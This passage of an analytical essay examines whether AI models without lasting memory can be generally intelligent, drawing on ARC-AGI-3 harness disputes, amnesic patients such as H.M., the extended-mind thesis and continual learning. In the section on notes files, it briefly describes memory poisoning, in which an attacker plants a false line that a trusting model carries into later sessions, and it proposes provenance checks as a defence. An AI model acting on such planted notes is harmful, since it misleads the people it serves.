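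Within days, Greg Brockman of OpenAI said of AGI, "For me personally, I do think we're there", and Jensen Huang of Nvidia announced that it had arrived. The 99.9% score was the most striking evidence in circulation when they spoke, but AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026), a review by an association of researchers in the field, found that neither man had named a definition, a test or a threshold. TNW therefore overstated the connection when it wrote that OpenAI had declared the AGI era on the strength of that score.

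The review compared Astra's published results with tests proposed since Turing. It concluded that no generally accepted empirical test of AGI exists. It also concluded that Astra's results gave evidence on several proposed dimensions of general intelligence, but that nobody had directly tested Astra on others. The review gave both ARC-AGI-3 scores and ARC Prize's warning that a perfect score would not prove AGI.

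AGI Society also objected to combining the achievements of different systems. OpenAI had just disclosed a proposed proof resolving a famous open problem about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move. A more capable internal model had generated the proof, and Astra had helped to formalise and check it. The proof did not show that Astra could have found it, though it might show what OpenAI could build.

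Mike Knoop, a co-founder of ARC Prize, wrote that "we lack evidence to call this AGI yet". ARC Prize pointed out that its games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike most of the real world. This limitation applies equally to the 99.9% and 62.7% scores, so deciding which harness is fairer would not settle whether Astra is AGI.

Scores near 100% soon became common. By late November 2026, ARC Prize's *Results* listed ARC-AGI-3 scores of 100.00% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2, 99.09% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and 97.72% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2. The list gives only one score per model, so readers cannot tell how much each score depended on the model's memory setup.

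### Should every model get the same memory?

One of ARC Prize's two reasons for a common harness was comparability. If every model receives the same information through the same interface, a difference in score is easier to attribute to the models. The Decoder reported that ARC Prize gave OpenAI this reason in July, when it defended a standardised approach without provider-specific settings.

The other reason was that people can build their own knowledge of the games into a harness. ARC Prize hired researchers to develop harnesses around three public games, then tried them on the rest. In a variant of one game, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.0% without a harness and 97.1% with one built at Duke University. In another game it scored 0.0% either way. *ARC-AGI-3* takes this as evidence that such harnesses do not carry over to new games. It argues that even the choice of tools could add human intelligence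 to the score.

OpenAI replied that it trains its models to reason privately with their earlier reasoning still available, and runs them that way in ChatGPT and in Codex, its coding product. A test that removes the earlier reasoning puts the model in a situation it was not trained for and that customers rarely encounter. OpenAI recommended comparing models under the settings used in real products.

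The Duke result does not count against OpenAI's settings, because OpenAI uses retained reasoning and compaction for every kind of long task and did not design them around these games. ARC Prize has a stronger argument, which is about comparability. If each provider supplies its own memory software, a difference between two scores may come from the software, and outsiders cannot read everything it passes on. But a uniform interface also affects models unequally, because a harness that discards private reasoning hurts a model that relies on it more than one that writes its reasoning in the visible reply.

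ARC Prize now reports results from both harnesses and labels them separately. This is better than reporting only one, because the Standard score measures how well models do with the same minimal support, while the Adapter score measures how well each does with the memory its provider designed for it.

### Harnesses that add more than memory

Other developers have reported very high scores with harnesses that do much more than preserve the history. *Our production SDK hit 99.95% on ARC-AGI-3*, a post by the makers of the agent-building toolkit Strands Agents, claims that score for Claude Opus 5, whose official score is 30.16%. The harness also let the model search a complete log of the game and write and run programs. The post mentions 25 games, the size of the public set, whereas the official score comes from the semi-private set. The 70-point difference therefore reflects the combined effects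 of different games, new tools and better memory.

Strands presents its harness as the one developers use for ordinary products. The underlying toolkit is general, but the code in the post defines a special runner that records ARC-AGI-3 boards and accepts moves in the benchmark's notation, with tools adapted from a research harness called PRO-LONG. The runner is therefore tailored to these games, although the published code contains no solutions to particular ones. The result is a vendor's claim about public games and is weak evidence of how Opus 5 would do on games its testers had never seen.

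*PRO-LONG* (2026) offers a cleaner comparison, testing the same coding agent with and without a full log of past events that it could search by writing programs. The log raised the agent's ARC-AGI-3 score by 18.0 points. Extra note-taking tools added little, and the log helped most clearly in games where the current board does not reveal how the game works. When ARC Prize tried Astra in PRO-LONG, the model wrote its own maze solver and other programs for particular games. ARC Prize attributes such results to the model and its tools together, since the human testers had no code interpreter or scratch pad.

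Notes can also give a model knowledge it didn't acquire itself. Bedi (2026), in *100% on the ARC-AGI-3 public set*, describes experiments by the software company Agno in which agents read manuals written by other agents. According to Agno, a small Gemini model scored 37.33% on its own and 96.42% with notes from GPT-5.6. The small model's weights were the same in both cases, and most of the improvement came from GPT-5.6's experience of the public games. The higher score is therefore weak evidence that the small model had become better at learning.

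### A missing ability or a missing memory?

Astra's 36-point gain could mean that the Adapter supplied an ability the model lacked. The Standard harness lets a model keep whatever it writes in its replies, so a model that loses track of a game may have failed to judge what it would need later. ARC Prize leans towards this view, saying that a future AGI should be able to solve the games under Standard conditions.

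The gain could also mean that the Standard harness put models at a disadvantage to human players, who remember their thoughts between moves. Someone who presses a key to test a guess still remembers the guess when the result appears. ARC Prize says that humans and AI received identical information, but this is true only of the instructions and the frames. The Adapter is closer to human conditions in this respect, though neither harness reproduces human memory, since people can't recall dozens of past grids cell by cell.

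Recordings of failed games don't settle whether the model's reasoning or the harness's memory caused the failure. In ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*, GPT-5.5 scored 0.43% and Opus 4.7 scored 0.18% under the Standard harness. ARC Prize observed that the models mistook unfamiliar games for Tetris or Breakout, and that winning one level often did not help them with the next. Mistaking a game for Tetris looks like poor reasoning, because a model can do it even with the whole history in view. Failing to apply a lesson to the next level is harder to interpret when the harness discards the reasoning that contained the lesson.

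Switching on each setting by itself would help. Lencevicius came close to doing this with Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash on four public games. All the harnesses in the table below kept the model's visible replies.

| Harness | Old turns | Invitation to take notes | Private reasoning | Mean score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Dropped | Yes | Discarded | 9.2 |
| Summary and notes | Summarised | Yes | Discarded | 63.1 |
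| Summary only | Summarised | No | Discarded | 36.3 |
| Provider Adapter | Summarised | No | Sent back | 71.8 |

Replacing truncation with a summary closed 86% of the gap between the two official harnesses, even though the harness still discarded the private reasoning. The model wrote the summary itself, so it could pick out much of what mattered when told to summarise. It had done this poorly under the Standard harness, where taking notes was optional.

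These figures are rough because Lencevicius chose games with a large known gap and counted one run for each game and harness. Two runs of the same game under the Standard harness scored 58 and 18. The summary-only score would rise from 36.3 to 49.7 if an earlier attempt replaced a disputed run, so the value of sending back private reasoning is particularly uncertain. Lencevicius did not test a harness that combined the reasoning with the invitation to take notes.

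A simpler experiment by Lencevicius shows what happens when a model loses a single fact. An OpenAI model, GPT-6 Luna, saw a fact, went through some routine steps, and then had to pick the fact from ten options. With the full history, it was always right. When the harness dropped the fact but let the model look it up again, the model did so and was still always right. When it could not look the fact up, it was right 7.5% of the time, about what guessing would give. A small Claude model also scored 100% when it could look the fact up again, but when it could not, it declined to choose and scored zero.

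The effect of notes is more informative than the drop itself, which is unsurprising. Inviting GPT-6 Luna to take notes raised its success rate from 7.5% to only 28.5%. Its notes contained the fact in 21.5% of the trials, and it answered correctly in all of those. It could use a note but usually failed to write the one it would need. This supports the idea that the model lacks an ability, at least for one inexpensive model in an artificial task.

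Other work on fixed models also suggests that losing memory hurts performance most when a system cannot recover what it lost. Lencevicius cites a 2026 study by Mehta and Datta in which dropping old history reduced success on simulated household tasks from 56.7% to 22.0%. But in a study of coding agents by Fan and colleagues, making removed material recoverable did not improve accuracy, perhaps because the agents could already reread the files. ARC-AGI-3 falls between these two cases, because a player who forgets what a key does can press it again, but each extra action lowers the score.

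The benefit of a provider adapter is not confined to OpenAI's models. *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) lists Provider Adapter runs for GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash. By Lencevicius's count of ARC Prize's published runs, Gemini won 9 of the 25 public games with the Adapter and none with the Standard harness. But the Adapter does not solve the games by itself, since Gemini still failed to win the other 16.

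Testers could also add a warning to the prompt that the harness will discard the model's private reasoning and eventually drop old messages. The launch prompt quoted in *ARC-AGI-3* states that the model's whole reply will carry over to the next turn, but it includes neither of these facts. If the warning raised Astra's Standard score close to its Adapter score, that would show that the model could already keep good notes and had scored lower because it lacked this information.

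The most direct test would put people under Standard conditions. Each person would make one move, write a note and leave, and a new player would take over with only the recent frames and the written replies, until the game ended. If these relay teams needed only slightly more actions than ordinary players, Astra's lower score would suggest poor note-taking. If they did much worse, a low Standard score would be weak evidence against a model's intelligence, because people would fail for the same reason.

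## Is a person who cannot form new memories still generally intelligent?

Brain damage has left some people with anterograde amnesia, the inability to form lasting new memories, so they live much as those relay players would. *Memento and Large Language Models* (Boaz, 2023) compares models like the one behind ChatGPT to people with this condition. The hero of Christopher Nolan's film *Memento* remembers his life up to a violent attack but forgets everything afterwards, so he records what matters in notes, photographs and tattoos. A language model likewise has what it learned in training, and anything later has to reach it through its context window.

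A defender of current AI could turn the comparison into an argument:

1. People with anterograde amnesia are generally intelligent.
2. A stateless model lacks only what they lack, the ability to form lasting new memories.
3. The lack of that ability therefore does not stop a model from being generally intelligent.

At most, the argument shows that a score of zero for long-term memory does not rule out general intelligence. It does not show that any model is generally intelligent. Critics of current models use the same comparison with amnesia to point out what the models lack. *Language Models Need Sleep* (2026) uses it to explain why models need a way to move what they pick up in context into longer-term storage. Gwern, in *LLM Daydreaming*, writes that "Frozen NNs are amnesiacs" (NNs are neural networks), and knows of no one with anterograde amnesia who has produced a major new idea.

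### What Henry Molaison lost and kept

Henry Molaison, whom researchers called H.M. during his lifetime, had epileptic seizures from the age of ten. By his twenties they had left him unable to work, and medication did not control them. In September 1953 the surgeon William Scoville removed tissue from the inner side of both temporal lobes, including much of the hippocampus. The seizures became less disabling, but Molaison could no longer recognise the hospital staff or find his way to the bathroom.

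When the psychologist Brenda Milner tested him in April 1955, he gave the date as March 1953 and his age as 27, although he was 29. Scoville and Milner (1957) report in *Loss of Recent Memory After Bilateral Hippocampal Lesions* that his IQ was 112, compared with 104 before the operation, and suggest that he did better because he was less drowsy. His memory quotient, a score on a similar scale, was only 67. Half an hour after eating lunch in front of Milner, he could not name any of the food or remember having eaten.

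Scoville and Milner studied ten patients and obtained both scores for seven of them.

| Patient | Tissue removed | IQ | Memory quotient |
|---|---|---|---|
| H.M. | Both sides, 8 cm | 112 | 67 |
| D.C., a doctor | Both sides, 5.5 cm | 122 | 70 |
| M.B., a former clerical worker | Both sides, 8 cm | 78 | 60 |
| A.Z., a domestic worker | Both sides, 5 cm | 96 | 84 |
| M.R. | Both sides, 5 cm | 123 | 81 |
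| I.S. | Both sides, 4 cm, sparing the hippocampus | 122 | 125 |
| E.G. | One side only, 9 cm | 93 | 90 |

Every patient with damage to both hippocampi had a lower memory quotient than IQ, while I.S. and E.G. had similar scores on the two measures. Most of the patients had psychiatric illnesses too severe to allow detailed testing before surgery, so Molaison's scores before and after the operation are the best evidence that the surgery left intelligence intact.

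Later research supports the same conclusion. *Compensating for Language Deficits in Amnesia I* gives Molaison's IQ as 116 at age 44 and 112 at 71–72. IQ compares people with others of their own age, so he kept pace with his contemporaries for four decades. But that study is about his language problems, which suggests he had lost more than memory. *Attenuated Boundary Extension Produces a Paradoxical Memory Advantage in Amnesic Patients* describes seven other patients with damage to the hippocampus on both sides. Their mean IQ was 105, and they had no problems except with memory.

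An IQ test suits such patients because it consists of short tasks that can be done without remembering the earlier ones. Scoville and Milner found that even their worst-affected patients could remember a three-figure number for several minutes if nobody distracted them. Molaison's score of 112 therefore shows that he could reason well for a few minutes at a time, but it is little evidence of how he would manage work that he had to resume after a break.

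*Impaired spatial and non-spatial configural learning in patients with hippocampal pathology* describes a PhD student who developed amnesia after an inflammation of the brain. His verbal IQ was 116, but his memory problems forced him to give up the degree. He might still have been able to read a paper or analyse a result, but a doctorate requires building on last month's reading and results. *LLM AGI will have memory, and memory changes alignment* says that people with dense anterograde amnesia are "not highly employable for knowledge work", and concludes that AI agents able to learn on the job would have a large economic advantage. People with milder memory loss have more options. A.Z., for example, complained of a poor memory but earned her living as a domestic worker.

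### What still improved with practice

Molaison could still learn some things. Milner had him trace the outline of a star while he could see his hand only in a mirror. He improved over three days, although he never remembered having tried the task before. *A Case of Post-Traumatic Retrograde and Anterograde Loss of Autobiographical Memory* reports that he also learned the layout of his house by walking through it every day. But his mother told Scoville and Milner that he did the same jigsaw puzzles day after day without getting any better at them.

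Clive Wearing, a British conductor and musicologist, had even more severe memory loss after a brain infection in 1985. He could retain new experiences for only seconds, but he could still play the piano and conduct a choir. In his diary, he wrote again and again that he was now awake for the first time, often crossing out earlier versions of the same claim. He did not accept the earlier entries as a true record even though they were in his own handwriting, so keeping notes was of limited use to him.

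### Growing up without memory for events

Molaison and Wearing acquired their language, knowledge and skills while their memories were normal, so their cases don't show whether someone could become intelligent without a normal memory.

In 1997 a team led by Faraneh Vargha-Khadem described three young people with damage to the hippocampus on both sides of the brain, which one suffered at birth, one by the age of four and one at nine. All three forgot the events of their daily lives, but they went to mainstream schools, and their speech, reading and factual knowledge were average or slightly below. The team concluded that the hippocampus is essential for memory of particular events (episodic memory) but not for memory of facts (semantic memory). Tulving and Markowitsch (1998) found the proposal convincing.

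Later groups of patients showed the same pattern. Vargha-Khadem, Gadian and Mishkin studied 11 people who had suffered the damage around birth or later in childhood, and found a selective memory loss rather than a general intellectual impairment. *Semantic memory in developmental amnesia* (Elward and Vargha-Khadem, 2018) reviews a study of 18 patients whose mean IQ was 95 and whose mean memory quotient was 61. Their working memory, literacy and numeracy were normal.

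One patient, Jon, suffered the damage soon after birth. On a visit to the London laboratory where researchers studied him, he found the lift at the underground station out of order and climbed 171 steps. By the time he arrived, he had forgotten the climb and said he had taken the lift. When the researchers asked how he knew, he replied, "I always take the lift!" He had still learned what usually happened on the journey.

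Patients who suffer the damage as adults seem to find new facts harder to learn. Elward and Vargha-Khadem describe a patient known as PS, who was 40 when a lack of oxygen damaged her hippocampus. She still knew the words and facts she had learned before, but did poorly with words that had entered the language since and with people who had since become famous. Jon may have done better because an infant's brain can reorganise itself around the damage. But researchers have not compared the two groups directly on the same tests, and adults with this kind of amnesia often have damage outside the hippocampus too.

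These cases show that a person can become intelligent without a normal memory for events, but they do not show that anyone can do so without lasting learning. Jon added to his vocabulary and knowledge of the world throughout childhood and retained what he learned. The children also had some hippocampus left, with volumes 28% to 62% below normal in the group of 18. The cases therefore help to support the claim that a machine can be generally intelligent if it learns facts and skills permanently but cannot recall particular conversations, but they offer less support for the same claim about a model that retains nothing.

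### Does a model lack only what the patients lack?

| | Molaison, injured at 27 | Jon, injured soon after birth | Stateless language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| What is missing | Lasting memory of new events and most new facts | Memory of most events in his life | Any trace of earlier calls |
| What still changes with practice | Motor skills, the layout of his house | Vocabulary, facts, routines | Nothing, once the call is over |
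| How long one episode lasts | About 30 seconds, longer if nobody distracts him | Normal working memory in patients like him | As long as the material fits in the context window |
| How it acquired its knowledge | 27 years of ordinary life | Repeated experience after the injury | Training before release |

A stateless model retains less from experience than either patient. Molaison was better at mirror drawing on the third day than on the first, but a stateless model doesn't improve at a puzzle, however often it receives the puzzle with the same context.

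A model can also use new information for much longer within a single episode than the patients could. *From Phineas Gage and Monsieur Leborgne to H.M* says that Molaison could hold information for about 30 seconds. At roughly three-quarters of a word per token, a context window of 128,000 tokens holds 96,000 words, or about eight hours of continuous speech. Within that window, a model can read the rules of an unfamiliar game, play it, and use what happened in the first round during the tenth, whereas Molaison would have forgotten the rules as soon as something distracted him.

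This difference weakens Gwern's argument from the lack of discoveries by people with amnesia. Someone who forgets a calculation when the telephone rings has little chance of making a discovery, but a model may have time to finish the work before the episode ends. Amnesia is also rare, so few people with it have been in a position to discover anything. If the proposed Navier–Stokes proof that OpenAI disclosed in 2026 is correct, an AI system has already made a discovery, and Gwern knew of no amnesic person who had. The proof would not show whether long episodes, stored notes or something else made the discovery possible.

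A model's training resembles Jon's learning in one respect. Training adjusts the weights over a huge number of examples, and the model usually retains the general fact but no record of when each example appeared. After training, Molaison is the closer comparison. *Language Models Need Sleep* treats the end of pre-training, the main stage of training, as the onset of the amnesia.

So a stateless model lacks something that amnesic patients have. One could still argue that the model's long episodes make up for the learning it lacks, but the clinical cases cannot support this, because no patient has had an eight-hour working memory. Testers would have to find out from the model's own performance whether they do.

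### Why do we call the patient intelligent?

Whether people with amnesia are generally intelligent also depends on the definition. When doctors say that a patient's intelligence is intact, they mean that the patient reasons, understands and speaks about as well as before. Definitions of AGI often require more. Someone with Molaison's memory could score at most slightly above 90% on Hendrycks and colleagues' battery, even with full marks for the other nine abilities. He would also fall far short of ARC Prize's definition, which requires learning any skill as efficiently as people do. But he might well meet Chen and colleagues' standard, which does not require perfection.

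A definition of AGI can exclude Molaison and still accept that he was intelligent, because it sets the standard at the full range of abilities of a healthy adult, and he had lost one of them. But people who use such a definition should not make the stronger claim that a system with no lasting memory has no intelligence at all, because the patients are good evidence against it.

Our reason for counting the patients as intelligent also matters. One possible reason is their present ability, which Milner measured. If Molaison was intelligent because he could understand a new problem and reason about it, then a machine that can do the same over an equally wide range of problems is intelligent in that sense too. This reading is the most favourable to the machine, but it supports only a claim about what the machine can do within one episode.

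Another possible reason is past learning. Molaison went to school, learned a trade and remembered it, so his ability came from his own earlier efforts. A trained model has also learned in the past, so anyone who relies on this reason needs to explain why training doesn't count. It might not count because it takes far more words than any child hears, or because engineers chose the material, although teachers choose much of a child's material too. But past learning may only be our usual explanation for present ability. Suppose an accident of physics produced an exact copy of Molaison. The copy would have learned nothing in the past, but he would answer Milner's questions as well as the original, and it would be odd to call only one of them intelligent.

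The remaining reason is that the patient belongs to a species whose members normally learn throughout their lives. *Assessing the nature of large language models* (2023) says that human general intelligence involves continuously learning new skills and facts and integrating them into existing memory, and contrasts this with a language model's static knowledge. On this view, amnesia damages an ability that humans normally have, whereas a stateless model was designed without it, so we could infer nothing about the model's intelligence from the patient's.

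Species membership is a poor way to judge ability, though it may explain why we see amnesia as a misfortune. A person in a deep coma is human but can't reason at all. Block's Martians would not become less intelligent if most of their species turned out to have poor memories. It's also unclear what would count as a machine's species. Gwern points out that engineers could train models continuously during use but choose not to, so a frozen model arguably belongs to a kind that can learn.

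Present ability seems the best of these reasons, because it explains why Molaison's IQ score is relevant and does not depend on his ancestry. The amnesia argument therefore supports the claim that a system can be intelligent within an episode without lasting memory. It does not show that such a system has everything a definition of AGI may require, which the argument's defenders need it to show.

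### Healthy people forget too

Comparing machines only with an ideal human memory would be unfair, because healthy memory is limited too. Most people can hold only about four to seven unrelated items in mind at once, so they write down long telephone numbers. They forget most of what they read within days. *Assessing the nature of large language models* calls human memory "notoriously inaccurate" and cites experiments on false recall, in which people hear a list such as "bed", "rest", "tired" and "dream", and many later remember hearing "sleep", which was not on the list. People's confidence in such memories does not reliably indicate whether they are right.

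People make up for these limits by writing. Few can multiply two six-digit numbers in their heads, but anyone who knows the method can do it with pencil and paper. When Turing described his general computing machine in 1936, he modelled it on a person calculating on paper. The machine follows rules that never change and writes everything it needs to keep on an unlimited tape. This shows that a device with unchanging rules can carry out any computation if it has enough room for notes, but not that it would learn quickly or write down the right things.

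Ordinary forgetting differs from Molaison's amnesia, however. A healthy adult may forget most of a book but still remember having read it, recognise its argument when a friend mentions it, and know the friend's name. A healthy adult's notes supplement a memory that already works.

### Otto's notebook

The central example in *The extended mind* (Clark and Chalmers, 1998) is Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease and depends completely on writing. He carries a notebook everywhere and writes down whatever he wants to remember. When he hears about an exhibition at the Museum of Modern Art in New York, he looks up the address in his notebook and walks to 53rd Street. Inga hears about the same exhibition, remembers that the museum is on 53rd Street, and walks there too.

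Inga believed that the museum was on 53rd Street before she recalled the address. Clark and Chalmers argue that Otto also believed this before he opened his notebook, because the notebook does for him what memory does for her. If a process would count as part of thinking inside the head, they see no reason to exclude it merely because it happens outside, so they count the notebook as part of Otto's mind.

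The philosopher Brie Gertler separates two claims in "The Extended Mind". The first is that a device can be part of a person's thinking, such as a calculator that someone keeps clipped on and uses all the time. The second, which she considers more contentious, is that beliefs can be stored outside the brain, as in the paper's example of Otto, a man with Alzheimer's disease who relies on a notebook. The first claim bears on whether a model's code tool is part of its thinking, and the second on whether its notes file holds some of its beliefs.

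Clark and Chalmers do not count every written record as memory. They point to four features of Otto's notebook:

- It is a constant in his life, and he rarely acts without consulting it when it would be relevant.
- He can get at the information directly and without difficulty.
- He automatically accepts what he finds there.
- He consciously accepted the information at some point in the past, and it is in the notebook for that reason.

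They are unsure whether the last feature is necessary, since a person might acquire a belief without ever consciously accepting it. The features exclude most of a library from Otto's beliefs. A book he has never opened may contain the museum's address, but he doesn't automatically accept everything in it and did not put the address there.

### Objections to the extended mind

The proposal started a long debate, and *The Extended Mind* (Menary, 2010) collects many of the replies. Frederick Adams and Kenneth Aizawa object that Clark and Chalmers confuse a cause of thinking with a part of it. A mathematician may need a pencil to calculate, but that does not mean the pencil does mathematics. Clark and Chalmers can answer that they rely on more than a causal connection. The address in the notebook guides what Otto does much as a remembered address guides Inga, whereas the pencil has no comparable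 role.

Adams and Aizawa also argue that thinking involves states that have meaning in their own right. The ink in Otto's notebook means "53rd Street" only because people read it that way, while Inga's memory, they say, needs no reader. Even if this objection works for people, it is hard to use against a model's notes alone, because philosophers disagree about whether anything in a language model has meaning in its own right. If nothing does, the objection applies as much to a fact stored in the weights as to one in a file.

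Robert Rupert objects that human memory has characteristics that a notebook lacks. People remember words better if they produce them themselves, and they find it harder to learn that Anna is married to Carl after learning that she is married to Ben. Otto's notebook stores any entry equally well, whoever came up with it and whatever he wrote there before. Rupert thinks that a science of memory would gain little by grouping such different things together. He prefers to say that Otto uses the notebook as a tool, which explains his behaviour without counting the notebook as part of his mind.

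Rupert gives a good reason not to expect notes to behave like human memory, and a psychologist who wants to explain how people remember should take it seriously. It matters less to a tester who, like Burnell and colleagues, disregards mechanism. An AI system that updated its weights might not have the characteristics of human memory either.

### Is a notes file like Otto's notebook?

Clark and Chalmers's conditions can be used to examine a model's notes file, even by someone who rejects their view of the mind. The file is constantly present if the harness loads it at the start of every session. If the model has to decide whether to search it, a tester can count how often it does so when a note would help. Otto remembers that he has a notebook, but Molaison might not have remembered one, since his mother had to tell him where to find the lawn mower even if he had used it the day before. If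 the harness always loads the notes, the model doesn't need to remember that they exist.

Easy access depends on the size of the file. A page of notes fits in the context window, so it is immediately available to the model. The model has to search a store as large as Reece's, and it can't use a fact that the search misses, just as Otto couldn't use a notebook he had lost.

Automatic acceptance causes more trouble. A model that doubted every line of its notes would have Wearing's problem and could not build on earlier work. But if it believes everything in the file, an attacker who inserts a false line can influence every later session. In *Memento*, people exploit the hero's trust in his notes in much the same way. Otto can check that an entry is in his own handwriting, and a harness can provide similar protection by recording where each note came from and preventing other programs from editing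 it.

The condition about past acceptance excludes notes supplied by someone else, such as GPT-5.6's manual for Agno's small Gemini model. That manual was more like a textbook than a memory, because the small model had never accepted its contents. Nobody knows whether a model *consciously* accepts anything, but a tester can check instead whether the system itself recorded the note.

A well-designed notes file could therefore meet most of the conditions, which would be a reason to treat it as part of the system's memory, but not to conclude that the system has a mind. Clark and Chalmers start with Otto, who plainly has a mind, and ask how far it extends. *When Memories Get Good* makes the bolder practical claim that context and stored memories can replace changes to the weights for most purposes, but it is an argument about likely progress and reports no tests.

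### Exams without notes

Intelligence tests do not let people use notes, because tasks such as repeating a list of digits are meant to measure unaided memory. This rule does not depend on any view about whether notes can be part of a person's mind.

At work, by contrast, people are allowed and sometimes expected to look things up. A doctor who checks a patient's allergies in the records is being careful, and a hospital would worry about one who relied on memory. If Otto's employer asked him for the museum's address, it would not matter that he had to look it up.

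A tester who wants to know whether a system can do an adult's work should therefore let everyone use notes, and could include people with amnesia in the comparison group. If the people with amnesia had the same notes and still could not carry a project through several weeks, while the system could, notes alone would not explain the system's success. The system might have succeeded because its episodes are longer, or because a harness brings up the right note without anyone having to remember that it exists.

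## Does it matter whether a system learns by changing its weights or by keeping notes?

A project that lasts several weeks calls for learning as well as memory. New employees pick up a firm's habits, stop repeating their early mistakes and get faster. AI systems can also improve after their release, for example by changing their weights or by keeping notes. Some people think a system is only really learning if its weights change, while others think only the improvement matters.

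### Ways to learn after release

In-context learning needs no lasting storage. A model given three invoices and the codes an accountant assigned to them can often code a fourth the same way, because the examples are in its context window. Notes and retrieval extend this to later sessions by putting saved text back into the context. The other methods train either a small adapter, such as a LoRA module, or all of the model's weights.

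| Method | What it keeps | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| In-context learning | The material itself, for one session | The session ends, or the material outgrows the window |
| Notes and retrieval | Text that outlasts the session | The system never wrote the fact down, or the search misses it |
| Added weight module | A correction to the model's calculation | The harness loads the wrong module, or the training taught too narrow a lesson |
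| Full weight update | Changes spread across the whole model | New training damages old abilities |

Training a model on something new can damage its old abilities, a problem known as catastrophic forgetting, which Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen described in 1989. A model with only two weights, w₁ and w₂, shows how this happens. The model multiplies its first input by w₁ and its second by w₂, then adds the results. On Monday it has to output 2 for the inputs (1, 1), which it does with both weights at 1. On Tuesday it has to output 0 for the inputs (1, 0). Training on Tuesday's example alone reduces w₁ to 0 but leaves w₂ unchanged, because the second input is zero. The model now outputs 1 for Monday's inputs instead of 2. Weights of 0 and 2 would give the correct output for both days, but training on Tuesday's example alone could not raise w₂ to 2.

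Engineers can reduce forgetting by mixing old examples into the new training, by protecting the weights that matter most for earlier tasks, or by training a separate adapter for each task. With separate adapters, the system has to find the right one for each new problem. *Continual Self-Improvement with Lightweight Experiential Latent Memories* (2026) describes a system that stored adapters called LoRA modules and searched for a suitable one for each maths-contest problem. Three modules accounted for about 72% of retrievals. In separate tests, one of the three made no difference, one helped with a single problem, and one made the results worse.

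Some designs use both methods. *Modular Memory is the Key to Continual Learning Agents* (2026) proposes that new experience should first enter working memory, then collect in a searchable store, and gradually move into the weights through infrequent training. A rule that accepted learning in weights but not in notes would be hard to apply to such a system, because the same lesson could start in the notes and later move into the weights.

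### The saxophone lesson

In a June 2025 essay on his Dwarkesh Podcast website, Dwarkesh Patel argued that language models' lack of continual learning is a "huge huge problem". He had spent over a hundred hours building tools to tidy transcripts and pick out clips, and rated the models five out of ten at these tasks. He still paid people to do them, because people noticed small things and improved with practice.

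Patel compared instructing a model to teaching the saxophone from written notes. A student tries once and makes a mistake, and the teacher sends her away and writes down what went wrong. The next student reads the notes, tries to play Charlie Parker, and fails too. Nobody learns the saxophone this way, however good the notes become. Patel expected text summaries to lose the same kind of unspoken knowledge in most work outside programming. Even in programming, he found that Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, would often undo a hard-won improvement after compacting its session into a summary, because the summary left out the reason for the improvement.

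The analogy works best for physical skills. Molaison got better at mirror drawing without remembering the practice, so he could not have written down what he learned. But each of Patel's students is a different beginner, whereas every call goes to the same trained model, which may already be able to do what the notes describe. Patel also reported that a model's suggestions improved within a session after he rewrote a few of its paragraphs. The model could therefore learn his taste from text, but it lost this when the session ended. His complaint amounts to a prediction that notes will carry too little from one session to the next.

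Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, replied in a comment on the essay that weight updates could work much like human learning. People notice that something went well or badly and adjust. Reinforcement learning, which makes rewarded actions more likely, could let a model adjust in the same way. He thought current models were worse than people at judging their own work and at learning from few examples, but he saw these as differences of degree. He also guessed that fine-tuning (further training on examples of a task) with a little reinforcement learning would solve Patel's podcasting problems.

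Patel gave even odds that by 2032 AI would learn any white-collar job as easily as a person does. In December 2025 he wrote on the Dwarkesh Podcast website that companies would probably release something they called continual learning within a year, but that matching people at it might take another five to ten years.

Henning distinguishes between storing experiences and learning from them, and counts only the second as continual learning. A home robot that can't remember which plants it watered last week lacks storage. Even with a perfect log, it would still need to learn from the log, for instance by working out that ferns wilt when it waters them daily and watering a new fern less often.

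The distinction is useful, but it does not separate notes from weights. The robot could write "water ferns every third day" in its notes and follow that rule for a fern it had never seen. A weight update could store the robot's log word for word and teach it nothing about ferns in general. Henning also says continual learning requires a system to refine its internal representations. Taken literally, this would exclude a robot with fixed weights even if all its plants thrived.

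### What notes cost

A model that learns by keeping notes has to process them again in every session. Suppose an assistant adds 2,000 tokens of notes per session and rereads all of them each time. After 500 sessions, the notes fill a million-token context window, and the model has read 2,000 × (1 + 2 + … + 500), or about 250 million tokens. That means it has processed each token of notes about 250 times on average. Twice as many sessions would require about four times as much reading and a window twice as large. Companies can reduce the repeated processing by caching earlier results, but cached text takes up just as much of the window.

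Compaction avoids most of this reading. Suppose the harness lets the notes grow to 40,000 tokens and then has the model rewrite them as 20,000. Over the same 500 sessions, the model reads about 14 million tokens of notes during its work and another 2 million for the rewrites, roughly a fifteenth of the original total.

By the end, 20,000 tokens must summarize a million tokens of notes. A detail from the first session must also survive 49 rewrites. If each rewrite has a 95% chance of keeping it, it has only an 8% chance of lasting to the end. At 99% per rewrite, that rises to 61%. A model that can tell which details matter is more likely to keep them, but it may not be able to tell in advance. The reason for Patel's improvement, for example, mattered only when the agent was about to undo that improvement.

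A system that uses retrieval keeps all its notes and reads only a few at a time, so it avoids both repeatedly reading them all and rewriting them. But the search may miss the right note, especially when nothing in the new task resembles the note's wording.

A weight update needs no rereading, but the training takes compute. If a nightly training run took as much compute as reading 200,000 tokens, rereading the full notes would take more than training after about 200 sessions. Reading compacted notes would always take less, at about 33,000 tokens per session. Compute is therefore a strong argument against keeping everything in the context, but a much weaker one against a system that summarises or searches its notes.

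### A fixed model with unlimited notes

A language model with fixed weights can carry out any computation if it has unlimited external memory, like the unlimited tape of Turing's machine. Schuurmans proved this for an existing model in *Memory Augmented Large Language Models are Computationally Universal* (2023). Without that memory, a model that can read only a limited input and always gives the same reply to the same input has a fixed limit on what it can compute.

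For the proof, Schuurmans had the model imitate a Turing machine that mathematicians already knew to be universal, meaning that it can run any program. It has only 15 states and two symbols, 0 and 1, which it reads from and writes on a tape. Each step works as follows:

1. The harness fetches the prompt for the current state from memory and inserts the symbol at the current place on the tape.
2. The model replies with the symbol to write, the direction to move and the next state. In state A, for example, if the symbol is 0, it should write 0, move right and go to state B.
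3. The harness saves the result and starts the next step, unless the model has told it to halt.

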